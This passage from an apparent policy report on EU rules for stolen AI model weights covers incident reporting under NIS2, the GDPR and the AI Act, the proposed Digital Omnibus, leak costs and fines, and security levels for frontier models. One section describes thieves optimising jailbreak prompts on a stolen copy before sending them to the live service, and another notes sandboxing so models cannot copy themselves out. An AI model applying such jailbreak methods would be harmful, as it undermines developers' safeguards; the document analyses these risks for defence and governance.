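The Commission plans to make the NIS2 templates mandatory through an implementing act. The EDPB's template is voluntary, so some national authorities may keep their own forms. According to Ropes & Gray, the EDPB's template also has fields for more detail than Article 33 of the GDPR requires, so the developer has more to find out before Thursday. But a developer without an EU establishment could reuse one set of answers for every authority that adopts the template. The Italian developer would gain little, because it notifies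 only one data protection authority.

The same is true of the NIS2 templates for most AI companies. Ropes & Gray gives the example of a cloud provider that has to report to the authority of every relevant member state, but Article 26 of NIS2 normally puts a cloud provider under the jurisdiction of a single state. The templates are probably more useful to a research organisation with labs in several countries.

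Ropes & Gray mentions no field for AI models in either template, and says it isn't yet clear how detailed the NIS2 templates will be. A field for leaked models would be useful if it covered whether the weights are complete and encrypted, whether the model has systemic risk, and what dangerous abilities its developer has found. Without one, the developer could still put these facts in a general description, for example: "An intruder used stolen staff credentials to copy the complete, unencrypted weights of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, plus 50,000 user conversations. Before release, tests showed that it could help attackers find software flaws." This is under 300 characters, so it would fit even in a Belgian form that allows 500. But a company in a hurry is more likely to mention a model's abilities if the form has a field for them.

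### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It would create a single entry point, a website run by ENISA that would pass a company's report to each authority that needs it. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six laws whose reports would go through the site, including NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act isn't among them, but DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's European trade association, calls for adding it and for using one template for all the laws.

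The proposal would limit GDPR notification to high-risk breaches and set a 96-hour deadline for it, but would leave NIS2's deadlines unchanged. A processor would still have to tell the controller about every breach.

The member states were divided over a central website. In a joint paper also called *Digital Omnibus*, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (2026) argued that it "would only add more complexity" to incident response. According to Taylor Wessing, member states also worried that the site could become a single point of failure. ENISA showed possible designs at a workshop in February, and according to slides circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), the site could technically accommodate different national requirements. This didn't settle whether countries wanted reports about their own companies to go through an EU system.

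The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position on 21 October 2026. Under that position, each country would have its own entry point for reports instead of sharing a single EU one, and the EU would run a website with information about reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

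An earlier compromise text of 21 May, also titled *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), kept the higher GDPR threshold. Controllers would still have to document every breach, including those they no longer reported. The EDPB would publish one list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely and another of circumstances in which it isn't. If the EDPB included leaked weights, the lists could settle how to treat them. However, it would have to review the lists only every three years, and extraction methods can improve much faster.

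The European Parliament has no position yet on the Digital Omnibus proposal. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it, according to Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December 2026 that Parliament had paused its negotiations because the EPP, its largest political group, was split. Critics outside Parliament object to the whole package, which the digital rights network EDRi calls "a deregulation agenda sold as simplification" in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Talks with the Council can't start until Parliament has a position, so the current rules still apply.

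Even if lawmakers agreed quickly, the changes would take years to apply to companies. Under the Commission's version, the entry point would have to work within 18 months of the law's entry into force, or 24 if ENISA needs longer. The new GDPR rules would start only then. The Council of the EU's May text allows 30 months for the national entry points. If the law took effect on 1 July 2027, the 18-, 24- and 30-month limits would fall on 1 January 2029, 1 July 2029 and 1 January 2030.

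### What the reform would do in the invented case

If the reform already applied in February 2027, a common entry point would reduce the six reports in the first week to five at best. The developer could combine its NIS2 and GDPR notifications on Thursday, but it would still have to file an early warning on Tuesday and a report to the AI Office on Saturday. The host would still file its own two reports. If the AI Office also received reports through the entry point, the developer's Thursday submission could cover that report too, and the total would fall to four.

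The 96-hour limit would move the GDPR deadline to Friday at 13:00, giving the developer another day to count the affected users. But if it used the extra day, it would have to submit the GDPR notification separately, after Thursday's NIS2 notification, and would be back to six reports. This is a small example of DIGITALEUROPE's concern that different deadlines force companies to send updates before they are ready.

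The higher threshold wouldn't excuse the developer from notifying, because a leak of conversations about users' health is likely to cause a high risk. If only the weights had leaked, the higher threshold would allow the developer to decide that the memorised data were mostly public, record its reasons and notify no data protection authority. ACN and the AI Office would still learn of the theft, but neither is responsible for checking whether the developer assessed the privacy risk properly.

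The choice between one entry point and many matters far more for a developer without an EU establishment. It could make one submission through ENISA's website instead of 45. With national entry points, it might still have to use a separate one in each country. White reports that the Council's position includes provisions on cross-border incidents, which could reduce the number of entry points the developer has to use.

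An improvement in the May text would help with corrections by letting companies retrieve what they had previously submitted through a national entry point. A developer that corrects a figure of 12,000 users to 9,000 could then see which earlier reports contain the old figure.

### Is reporting worth the trouble?

The best reason to report quickly is that it can help other potential victims. If the host gives the CCB the address of the server that received the weights, the CCB can pass it to other hosts, which can search their own traffic for it. There may be little time to do this. In the Fireworks case, the intruder read Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. A report to an authority the following day would have come too late for Uber, but a direct warning to customers within hours might have helped, which is a reason to call customers before filling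 in forms.

In rare cases, a report might also help to remove the stolen copy. If the intruder stored it on a rented server, the police might be able to seize the server before anyone else downloads the file. Once the weights are on public forums, takedown requests do little to stop them spreading, as Meta found with LLaMA.

Regulators also gain a record they can use later. ACN learns little from one report of a stolen credential, but from ten similar reports by different hosts it would learn which weakness to warn about. A dated report makes it harder for a company to change its account of what it knew and when.

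Reporting takes time from the people who are trying to stop the attack. If each of the developer's four reports in the first week takes two people three hours, the total is 24 hours, a fifth of the working week of a three-person security team. Lawyers can write much of the text, but they have to get the facts from the same engineers. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* cites estimated savings of at least €1 billion a year from the whole Digital Omnibus package, which also covers cookies and data sharing, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of incident reports.

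The reports also put sensitive details in more places. By Saturday, four authorities would have an account of how somebody stole a valuable model, perhaps before the host had fixed the weakness. A central entry point would hold many such accounts, making it an obvious target for spies. Companies can limit this risk by leaving out the architecture, passwords and any technical detail that an authority doesn't need yet.

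Telling users is riskier for the investigation than telling an authority. *Don’t tell them now (or at all)* argues that an attacker will probably find out as soon as the first users do, and may then erase evidence or switch to another method. A short delay can therefore help everyone except the attacker, but a dishonest company could use the same argument to keep its users uninformed for months. In the invented case, the developer could reasonably wait a day while the host shuts the intruder out, but would have much less reason to wait after that.

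Another concern is that an authority could easily overlook a stolen frontier model among the many reports it receives. The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey counted an average of 443 personal data breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, up 22% on the year before. That is about 160,000 a year, and many concern small mistakes such as an email to the wrong person. This supports a higher threshold for minor breaches, or a form that makes a leaked model easy to spot, but it's a poor reason to leave the theft of such a model unreported.

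Under-reporting is harder to measure, because authorities can't count incidents they never hear about. The FBI had a rare chance to measure it after infiltrating the ransomware group Hive in 2022, when it could compare the group's victims with the reports it had received. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. Most of them may have had no legal duty to do so, so the share could be higher under NIS2. But ransomware is hard to miss, because the attackers lock a company's files and demand money. A company whose weights someone has copied can keep working as usual, and may never discover the leak and so never report it.

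## What does a leak cost the company?

A leak of weights mainly costs a developer future sales, and how much depends on how long its model would have stayed ahead of models anyone can download. For general-purpose models, that lead was about three to four months in late 2026. A developer can sue a known thief, but it loses much of its legal protection once the weights are public. Fines can reach hundreds of millions of euros for the largest companies, though no fine for leaked weights is publicly known. Small companies that depend on a single specialised model are probably the most exposed.

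### The lost head start

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to *The price of the frontier* (Poleg). Developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. Final runs made up 12% of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

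A thief who takes the weights avoids all of these costs. A rival who gets only the architecture and training code can still skip many of the experiments. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, that could save the rival at most $4.5 billion. The real saving would be much smaller, because some of that money paid for research on later models and followers don't repeat every experiment. For comparison, MiniMax's whole computing budget for research and development was $141 million over a year. A configuration file alone would save a rival far less than training code with notes on what had failed.

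If followers save on experiments by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The head start from stolen weights shrinks as open-weight models improve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January on its own index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October.

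If a thief copies the best public model on the day of its release, a free model will probably match its general abilities about four months later. If the theft happens two months after release, the thief's lead is about two months. Stealing an unreleased model gives a longer lead, because the four months are counted from the model's public release.

Stolen methods can keep their value for longer, until other developers discover or publish them. The estimates are also of little use for specialised models. If a company trained a model on its own records, nobody else may ever release an equivalent.

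### Suing the thief and later users

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to copy a file containing a trade secret without authorisation, or to use a secret acquired that way. Later users also break the law if they knew, or should have known, that the secret came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. A start-up that used a competitor's unreleased model offered by an anonymous seller could hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect this.

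A court can order an infringer to stop using the weights, destroy its copies and withdraw products that benefit significantly from them. It can also issue a temporary order before the full trial. To get one, the developer must provide evidence that the secret exists and belongs to it, and that somebody has unlawfully taken it, is using it or is about to use it. The developer must then start full proceedings within the time the court sets. If the court sets none, the limit is 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer.

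Damages can cover the developer's lost profits and take account of the infringer's unfair gains. If those are hard to calculate, the court can award a lump sum based on at least the licence fee the infringer would have paid.

A company that used the stolen model in good faith may be able to pay compensation instead of giving up the model, if a ban would harm it disproportionately and money would reasonably satisfy the developer. The payment can't exceed the licence fee for the period in which the court could have banned the use. If the licence fee is €20,000 a month and that period is eight months, for example, the limit is €160,000. This protects a hospital whose IT supplier installed a stolen model without telling it.

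All of this depends on the weights still being secret. Stolen weights remain secret if the thief doesn't share them, but a few days on a popular download site would end their secrecy. If the file was online for ten minutes and only two people downloaded it, the weights may still qualify as secret. An architecture is harder to keep secret after a leak, because people who read it can remember it after the page is taken down.

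Once the weights are public, a court must lift an order banning someone from using them if that person wasn't responsible for the publication. The thief who posted them therefore can't get a ban lifted by doing so, but everyone who downloads them afterwards has a strong defence against one. The Directive's article on damages has no similar cut-off, so a rival that secretly used the weights for six months before somebody else posted them could probably still owe damages for those months.

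Proving that a rival used the secret can be difficult too. Stolen weights are fairly easy to recognise if the developer can examine the rival's model, because even a fine-tuned copy's weights are close to the original's. Stolen code leaves less evidence in the finished model. Beck Reed Riden, a US law firm, discusses xAI's allegations that one former employee uploaded its code base to a personal account and another copied code before joining OpenAI. The firm doubts that anyone without deep access to a rival's systems could tell whether a particular piece of code contributed to the rival model's abilities.

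A company may be able to prove the theft but not how much it lost. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a US appeal in which the company won an injunction but no damages, because it hadn't separated the revenue due to its secrets from other revenue. The EU's licence-fee method would make such a claim easier, but a court would still need evidence of what a licence was worth. Few developers sell licences to their best weights, so there may be no market price.

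A thief outside the EU may also ignore a European court. In a thesis on the Directive, Dubey (2026) argues that even within the EU, differences in national procedure and unsettled rules on cross-border cases leave significant legal uncertainty. The Commission's first full evaluation of the Directive was due in June 2026 but was still pending when Dubey wrote in August.

### Attacks prepared on a private copy

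A thief can use the weights of a stolen model to calculate how changing each word of a prompt affects the chance of a forbidden answer. Because the thief can develop the attack on the copy, the developer may see only one strange request when the thief sends the prompt to the live service.

An attack developed on the stolen copy may still fail against the live service, which may have filters that the thief doesn't have or may already run a newer model. But developers often build new versions by training old ones further, so a weakness found in the stolen copy could remain in later versions. The developer may have to add filters, train the model to resist new attacks, or replace it earlier than planned.

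Leaked program code carries a similar risk. After about 512,000 lines of code from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, CPO Magazine warned that attackers could search them for new ways to breach the tool. AI makes this search cheaper. Epoch AI reports that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Finding unknown flaws in leaked code is a different task, but it also depends on a model's ability to read code and work out how to exploit it.

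### Customers, insurance and extortion

A developer's customers may leave because a cheaper copy exists or because they no longer trust its security. Loss of trust matters most to a hosting company, which sells safekeeping as well as computing power. Its contracts may let customers leave or claim compensation, but they commonly cap the amount, often at about a year's fees. Under a one-year cap, a customer who pays €600,000 a year and whose leaked model cost €5 million to develop would recover at most 12% of that cost.

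Insurance is likely to pay for only part of the loss. Cyber policies commonly cover investigators, lawyers and the cost of notifying people, but often exclude the lost value of the company's own trade secrets. Coverage for fines depends on the policy and on national law.

The thief may also demand money to keep the files private. Hackers stole data from Mercor, a supplier of AI training data that investors had recently valued at $10 billion. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Mercor paid the ransom, but it wasn't clear whether the hackers would release or sell the data anyway. A company that pays for the return of stolen weights takes the same risk, because it can't check that the thief has deleted every copy.

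The price that a thief asks is also a poor measure of what the company has lost. TeamPCP's offer of Mistral's code, at no more than $25,000, came to about $56 per repository. Several things could explain so low a price:

- The buyer couldn't be sure that the files were real. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence at the time that they were.
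- The files may not have been very valuable. Mistral said that the affected data weren't part of its core code, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.
- A lawful competitor, which could make the most money from the code, would risk a lawsuit by using it.
- The seller didn't have to recover the cost of writing the code and could sell it more than once.

A thief can also demand a ransom for material that isn't secret. Hackers demanded one from the software company Grafana Labs for code it had already made public, and the company refused, according to The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code*.

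### Fines

Each of the three main laws sets a maximum fine as a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last two columns show the maximum fine for companies with turnovers of €80 million and €10 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | €80 million company | €10 billion company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 security or reporting duties, essential entity | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €200 million |
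| NIS2 security or reporting duties, important entity | €7 million or 1.4% | €7 million | €140 million |
| GDPR security or notification duties | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €200 million |
| GDPR basic principles, including confidentiality | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €400 million |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €300 million |

Member states can set higher maximum fines under NIS2. The fixed maximums are a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For the company with €80 million in turnover, €20 million is a quarter. People harmed by a GDPR infringement can also claim compensation. If 12,000 users each received €100, the company would pay €1.2 million.

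A NIS2 authority can't fine a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined under the GDPR, as IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026) explains. Suppose an intruder steals weights and chat logs through an account protected only by a password. If the data protection authority fines the company for the weak login, the NIS2 authority can't fine it for that too, though it can still order the company to fix the login. The NIS2 authority could probably also fine the company for reporting the theft three weeks late under NIS2, because the delay is separate conduct. The rule doesn't mention the AI Act, so the AI Office could impose its own fine, subject to the EU's general protection against double punishment.

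The CNIL fined the French operators Free Mobile and Free €42 million in January 2026 over a breach affecting 24 million subscribers, or €1.75 per subscriber (Philippe, Bouafy and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). It criticised the companies for letting users into their private network without a second login check and for failing to detect intruders effectively. An attacker could steal model weights through the same weaknesses. The fine was for poor security, so a company that had protected its weights well might not be fined even if a skilled attacker stole them.

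### A simple estimate of the expected loss

The expected yearly loss is the chance of a theft in a given year multiplied by the total cost of a theft. The table uses an invented developer with a turnover of €500 million and a gross profit of €300 million, all from one model. The middle column shows a rough central assumption for each input, and the last column shows how the expected loss changes if only that input moves from its low to its high value.

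| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected yearly loss, low to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of theft in a year | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | €90,000 to €1.8 million |
| Share of profit lost to users of the copy | 1% | 5% | 20% | €280,000 to €660,000 |
| Months until free models catch up | 2 | 4 | 12 | €310,000 to €560,000 |
| Share of a year's profit lost through damaged trust | 0% | 2% | 10% | €240,000 to €840,000 |
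| Investigation, lawyers and new defences | €2 million | €5 million | €16 million | €300,000 to €580,000 |
| Average fine, allowing for the chance of none | €0 | €2 million | €20 million | €320,000 to €720,000 |

With the central values, users of the copy cost the developer €5 million in profit (5% of €300 million for a third of a year). Damaged trust costs €6 million, the response €5 million and the fine €2 million. The total is €18 million, so a 2% annual chance of a leak gives an expected loss of €360,000 a year.

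The chance of theft matters most, partly because its range is so wide, and there is little evidence to narrow it. Three years without a theft at ten labs would still be compatible with a yearly chance of nearly 10% at each, even if the labs would have detected any theft. Whether protection is worth its cost can depend on the probability chosen. A measure that halves the chance is worth €180,000 a year if the chance was 2%, and €900,000 if it was 10%.

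Real companies seem to take the risk more seriously than the central estimate justifies. Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If a similar delay cost the invented developer 2% of a year's profit, that would be €6 million, or almost 17 years of expected losses. Anthropic may have expected a higher chance of theft or a larger loss, or it may have counted possible harm to the public, which the estimate leaves out.

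### Are leaks ruinous?

If every cost input in the table takes its high value, a theft costs the developer €126 million, or 42% of a year's gross profit. A loss that size could force the developer to lay off staff or delay its next model, but one with cash or patient investors could survive.

The known cases also suggest that a developer can recover from a leak. Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024, less than five months after "miqu" appeared online. Meta's share price almost tripled in 2023, the year LLaMA leaked. Investors still raised Anthropic's valuation after it leaked Claude Code. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) gave the valuation as around $380 billion in April, and *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind, 2026) describes a later funding round that valued the company at $965 billion.

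These cases are weak evidence of what the theft of a current flagship model would cost. "Miqu" was an old model, Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers for free, and the Anthropic leak didn't include weights. All three companies were also growing quickly or had other large businesses, so their value could have risen even if the leak caused a loss.

Share prices could in principle show the loss more directly, but most AI developers were private companies when their leaks happened. For a listed company, researchers can compare the change in its share price in the days around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market, which removes much of the effect of general growth. But the price falls only if investors learn something new and think it matters, so a theft that the company keeps secret has no effect on it.

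Closed models sell well even though free ones are available, which is better evidence that a leak need not be ruinous. Customers can already download a model that is about three months behind the best, yet Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies, several of which release their weights, earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers evidently pay for more than good weights. They also need computers to run the model, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

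But customers may pay so much because the closed models are three months ahead, and a leak of the newest one would remove that advantage. The danger is greatest if the weights become public, because trade secret law might then no longer stop other hosts from selling access to them at a lower price. The developer might still have a copyright claim, but whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. The developer could have to cut its own prices until it released a better model.

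A small company with one specialised model is more likely to fail after a leak. The 30-person start-up with a protein model has no large cloud business and no replacement model due in four months. If customers can get the same file for free, the start-up has little left to sell except support. Its investors may also refuse to fund the next model, even if its current customers stay.

### Does it pay to stay silent?

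Some of the loss comes from disclosure. A rival can use stolen weights whether or not anyone knows about the theft, but customers will leave over the company's poor security only after they learn of the leak. Disclosure still helps customers, who can move to a safer provider or change their passwords.

In the central estimate, disclosing a theft costs the hypothetical developer €8 million in damaged trust and the average fine. Hiding the theft costs nothing if nobody finds out, but if somebody does, the developer loses the €8 million and perhaps another €10 million in extra fines and lost trust. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding the theft costs €18 million × q on average, which is less than the cost of disclosure whenever q is below 44%.

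If the chance of discovery is 20%, staying silent costs €3.6 million on average. For silence to cost as much as disclosure, the extra penalty would have to be €32 million instead of €10 million. The higher figure is more than twice the maximum fine this developer could receive for failing to report under any one of the three laws.

If the developer reports the leak confidentially to an authority and its customers don't find out, its expected cost is the average fine of €2 million. Silence is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 11%. Confidential reports to CSIRTs and the AI Office are therefore easier to obtain than public announcements, and an authority that published every report it received would probably receive fewer. The developer can't keep the leak confidential when the GDPR requires it to tell the people affected.

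Disclosing a theft can also reduce the loss. Once a developer warns a company that the model it is using was stolen, the company can no longer claim to be using it innocently. A developer that wants a court order against the thief has to tell the court about the theft, but the court can keep the secret itself confidential. When data protection authorities set a fine, they consider whether the developer reported the breach itself. If the developer hides the theft, the thief can threaten to expose the failure to report it as well as the weights.

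The chance of discovery depends heavily on who the thief is. Users may recognise a stolen model posted online, as they did with "miqu", and a criminal who wants a ransom may publish samples to prove the theft. A foreign intelligence service that wants to use the weights privately has no reason to publish anything, so the developer has the strongest financial incentive to stay silent when the thief is a state.

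## How should protection scale with the harm a leaked model could do?

A company should protect a model according to the worst harm a stolen copy could do and the strongest attacker likely to want it. NIS2, the GDPR and the AI Act all require security in proportion to risk, but each covers harm to different people, and none sets a security level for a particular model. Developers therefore mostly choose their own level, and several refer to a five-step scale that RAND published in 2024. No developer is known to have reached the top step.

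### Whose harm does each law count?

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems a company uses for its work and services. The company must consider its size, its exposure to risk, and how likely and how severe an incident would be, including the effects on society and the economy. Article 32 of the GDPR sets a similar requirement, but it concerns the risk to people's rights and freedoms from the use of personal data.

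Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. It requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Recital 115, providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft, and could secure the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

| Rule | Whose harm counts | Does the text mention cost? |
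| --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Users of the company's services, other services, and society and the economy | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 32 | People put at risk by the use of personal data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | The public, if the harm is on a large scale | No |

NIS2's duty to protect a model seems broader than its duty to report a theft. The reporting triggers for cloud providers leave out most of the harm a thief could do to strangers, such as fraud, but Article 21, which sets the duty to protect, includes effects on society. A provider might argue that Article 21 covers incidents that affect services, not crimes someone later commits with a stolen file. On that reading, the reference to society would add little when the incident is a theft.

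These rules give the least weight to a company's own loss, which is probably the main consideration in its security budget. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €500 million had a 2% yearly chance of theft and an expected loss of €360,000 a year. Suppose a theft also had a 1% chance of leading to €10 billion of damage to other people. That would add €2 million a year in expected damage (2% × 1% × €10 billion), more than five times the developer's own expected loss. A developer that spent only enough to protect itself would therefore spend far too little.

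The law doesn't always correct this. None of the three laws requires the 30-person start-up with a protein-design model to secure its weights, even if those weights could help someone design a toxin.

### The Code of Practice's security commitment

The Code of Practice, which sets the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, also has the EU's most detailed rules on protecting them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security must stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The goal must also reflect what the company's models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later.

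The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. The company keeps a register of every device and place holding a copy of the weights, encrypts the copies, and decrypts them only into temporary memory. It limits which people and programs can reach the weights, and reviews their access at least every six months. It checks the backgrounds of staff with access, runs models in closed environments so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere, and hires outsiders to test its defences. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal, and can phase the measures in as its models become more capable.

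The main weakness is that each company chooses its own security goal. States fall only under "other expected threat actors", so two developers with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions about whether to defend against foreign intelligence services. Each has to explain its choice to the AI Office in a report on the model, including how far its security follows guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office can therefore compare the two, but the Code sets no minimum level of security that both must meet.

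The commitment's only exemption is for models whose capabilities are, in the European Commission's words, "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a freely downloadable one. Since downloadable models are only about three months behind the leading ones, even a leading model could become exempt soon after its release.

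The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models, but it requires signatories to interpret its commitments in light of systemic risk. The better reading is therefore that they should compare models on the abilities that create that risk. A closed model could score below an open one on most tests and still be better at finding software flaws, so a company that looked only at average scores could stop protecting the more dangerous model.

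Stolen weights might also count as available for download. If a thief posts a leading model on a public site, every developer with a weaker model could then claim the exemption. That may be sensible for general abilities, but it doesn't protect people whose data a model has memorised. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a company still has to protect weights that contain personal data.

### RAND's five security levels

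RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system can probably stop, and then lists measures that experts thought would achieve it.

| Level | Attacker the system should usually stop | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Two-step login, software updates, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security tests |
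| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, weights that stay encrypted during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically checked hardware |

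SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should stop most of its few highest-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attacks, one attack in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 through four. Real layers are rarely that independent. An administrator may have the passwords to several of them, and none of them protects a forgotten copy of the weights on another server.

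RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer should limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

Limits on outgoing data also caused disagreement. Suppose a server generates 10,000 four-byte tokens a second. A hardware limit of 40 kilobytes a second would let it serve customers normally, while stealing a one-terabyte weight file would take 289 days. But a large service might generate 10 million tokens a second across all its servers, and a thief who controlled all of that traffic could get the same file out in about seven hours. The limit therefore works well only if the developer sets it for each machine and an intruder can't control many machines at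 once.

The levels describe only what a system can resist, so a developer still has to decide which level its model needs.

### What the leading developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Most of the demanding security levels are in the second group:

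| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Security roughly equal to SL4 |
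| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Security roughly equal to SL4 |

The number in ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a developer could meet Anthropic's standard without reaching SL3. The controls Anthropic had planned for ASL-3 were still substantial, including temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval and fake weight files that raise an alarm if opened.

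Earlier versions were also stricter about pausing development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's former promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 the company replaced that promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

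Anthropic has since determined that it has met the threshold for automated research, according to a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based the decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. By Anthropic's own analysis, a developer in its position should therefore have security close to SL4, but its policy doesn't commit it to reaching that level unilaterally.

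Google DeepMind tied its levels more directly to RAND's. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that greatly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it warned that one company's security does less good if others don't match it. SL2 seems low for a model that could help with a biological weapon, because RAND didn't design that level to stop insiders or determined criminal groups.

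The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed types of security control but didn't set a RAND level. It required these controls for models with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For the more dangerous "Critical" category, it required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

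### What is known about their actual security?

Developers don't publish their RAND level, and a precise account of their defences would help attackers. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting weights, reports that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND's SL2 measures include keeping weights only on servers, so a developer with a copy on a laptop would miss part of the SL2 benchmark however well it guarded its data centre.

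According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run real work in them to measure the lost productivity. It had spent less effort on the accompanying physical security, but planned to run some models in isolation soon.

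Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. This could help detect theft through outgoing data, because a thief who hides pieces of a weight file among normal answers has to change some of those answers.

The most detailed public plan for the top level is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls in 10 families and focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. Adding a login check to a finished data centre is easier than rebuilding it to disconnect the network holding the weights from the outside world. The standard is also meant to limit lost productivity and be easy to update. Its publication doesn't show that a working system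 can resist a leading state.

### Grading four systems

These levels are most useful when a company first separates the kinds of harm a leak could do. The table scores three: harm to people whose data the model contains, harm someone could do with the model's abilities, and lost business. A score of 0 means little or no extra harm, 1 means limited harm, 2 means serious harm that the victims can mostly recover from, and 3 means severe harm that is hard to reverse. The scores are rough judgements about typical cases.

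| System | Privacy | Misuse | Commercial | Strongest likely thief | Suggested level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shop's recommendation model | 1 | 0 | 2 | Ordinary hacker or unscrupulous competitor | SL2 |
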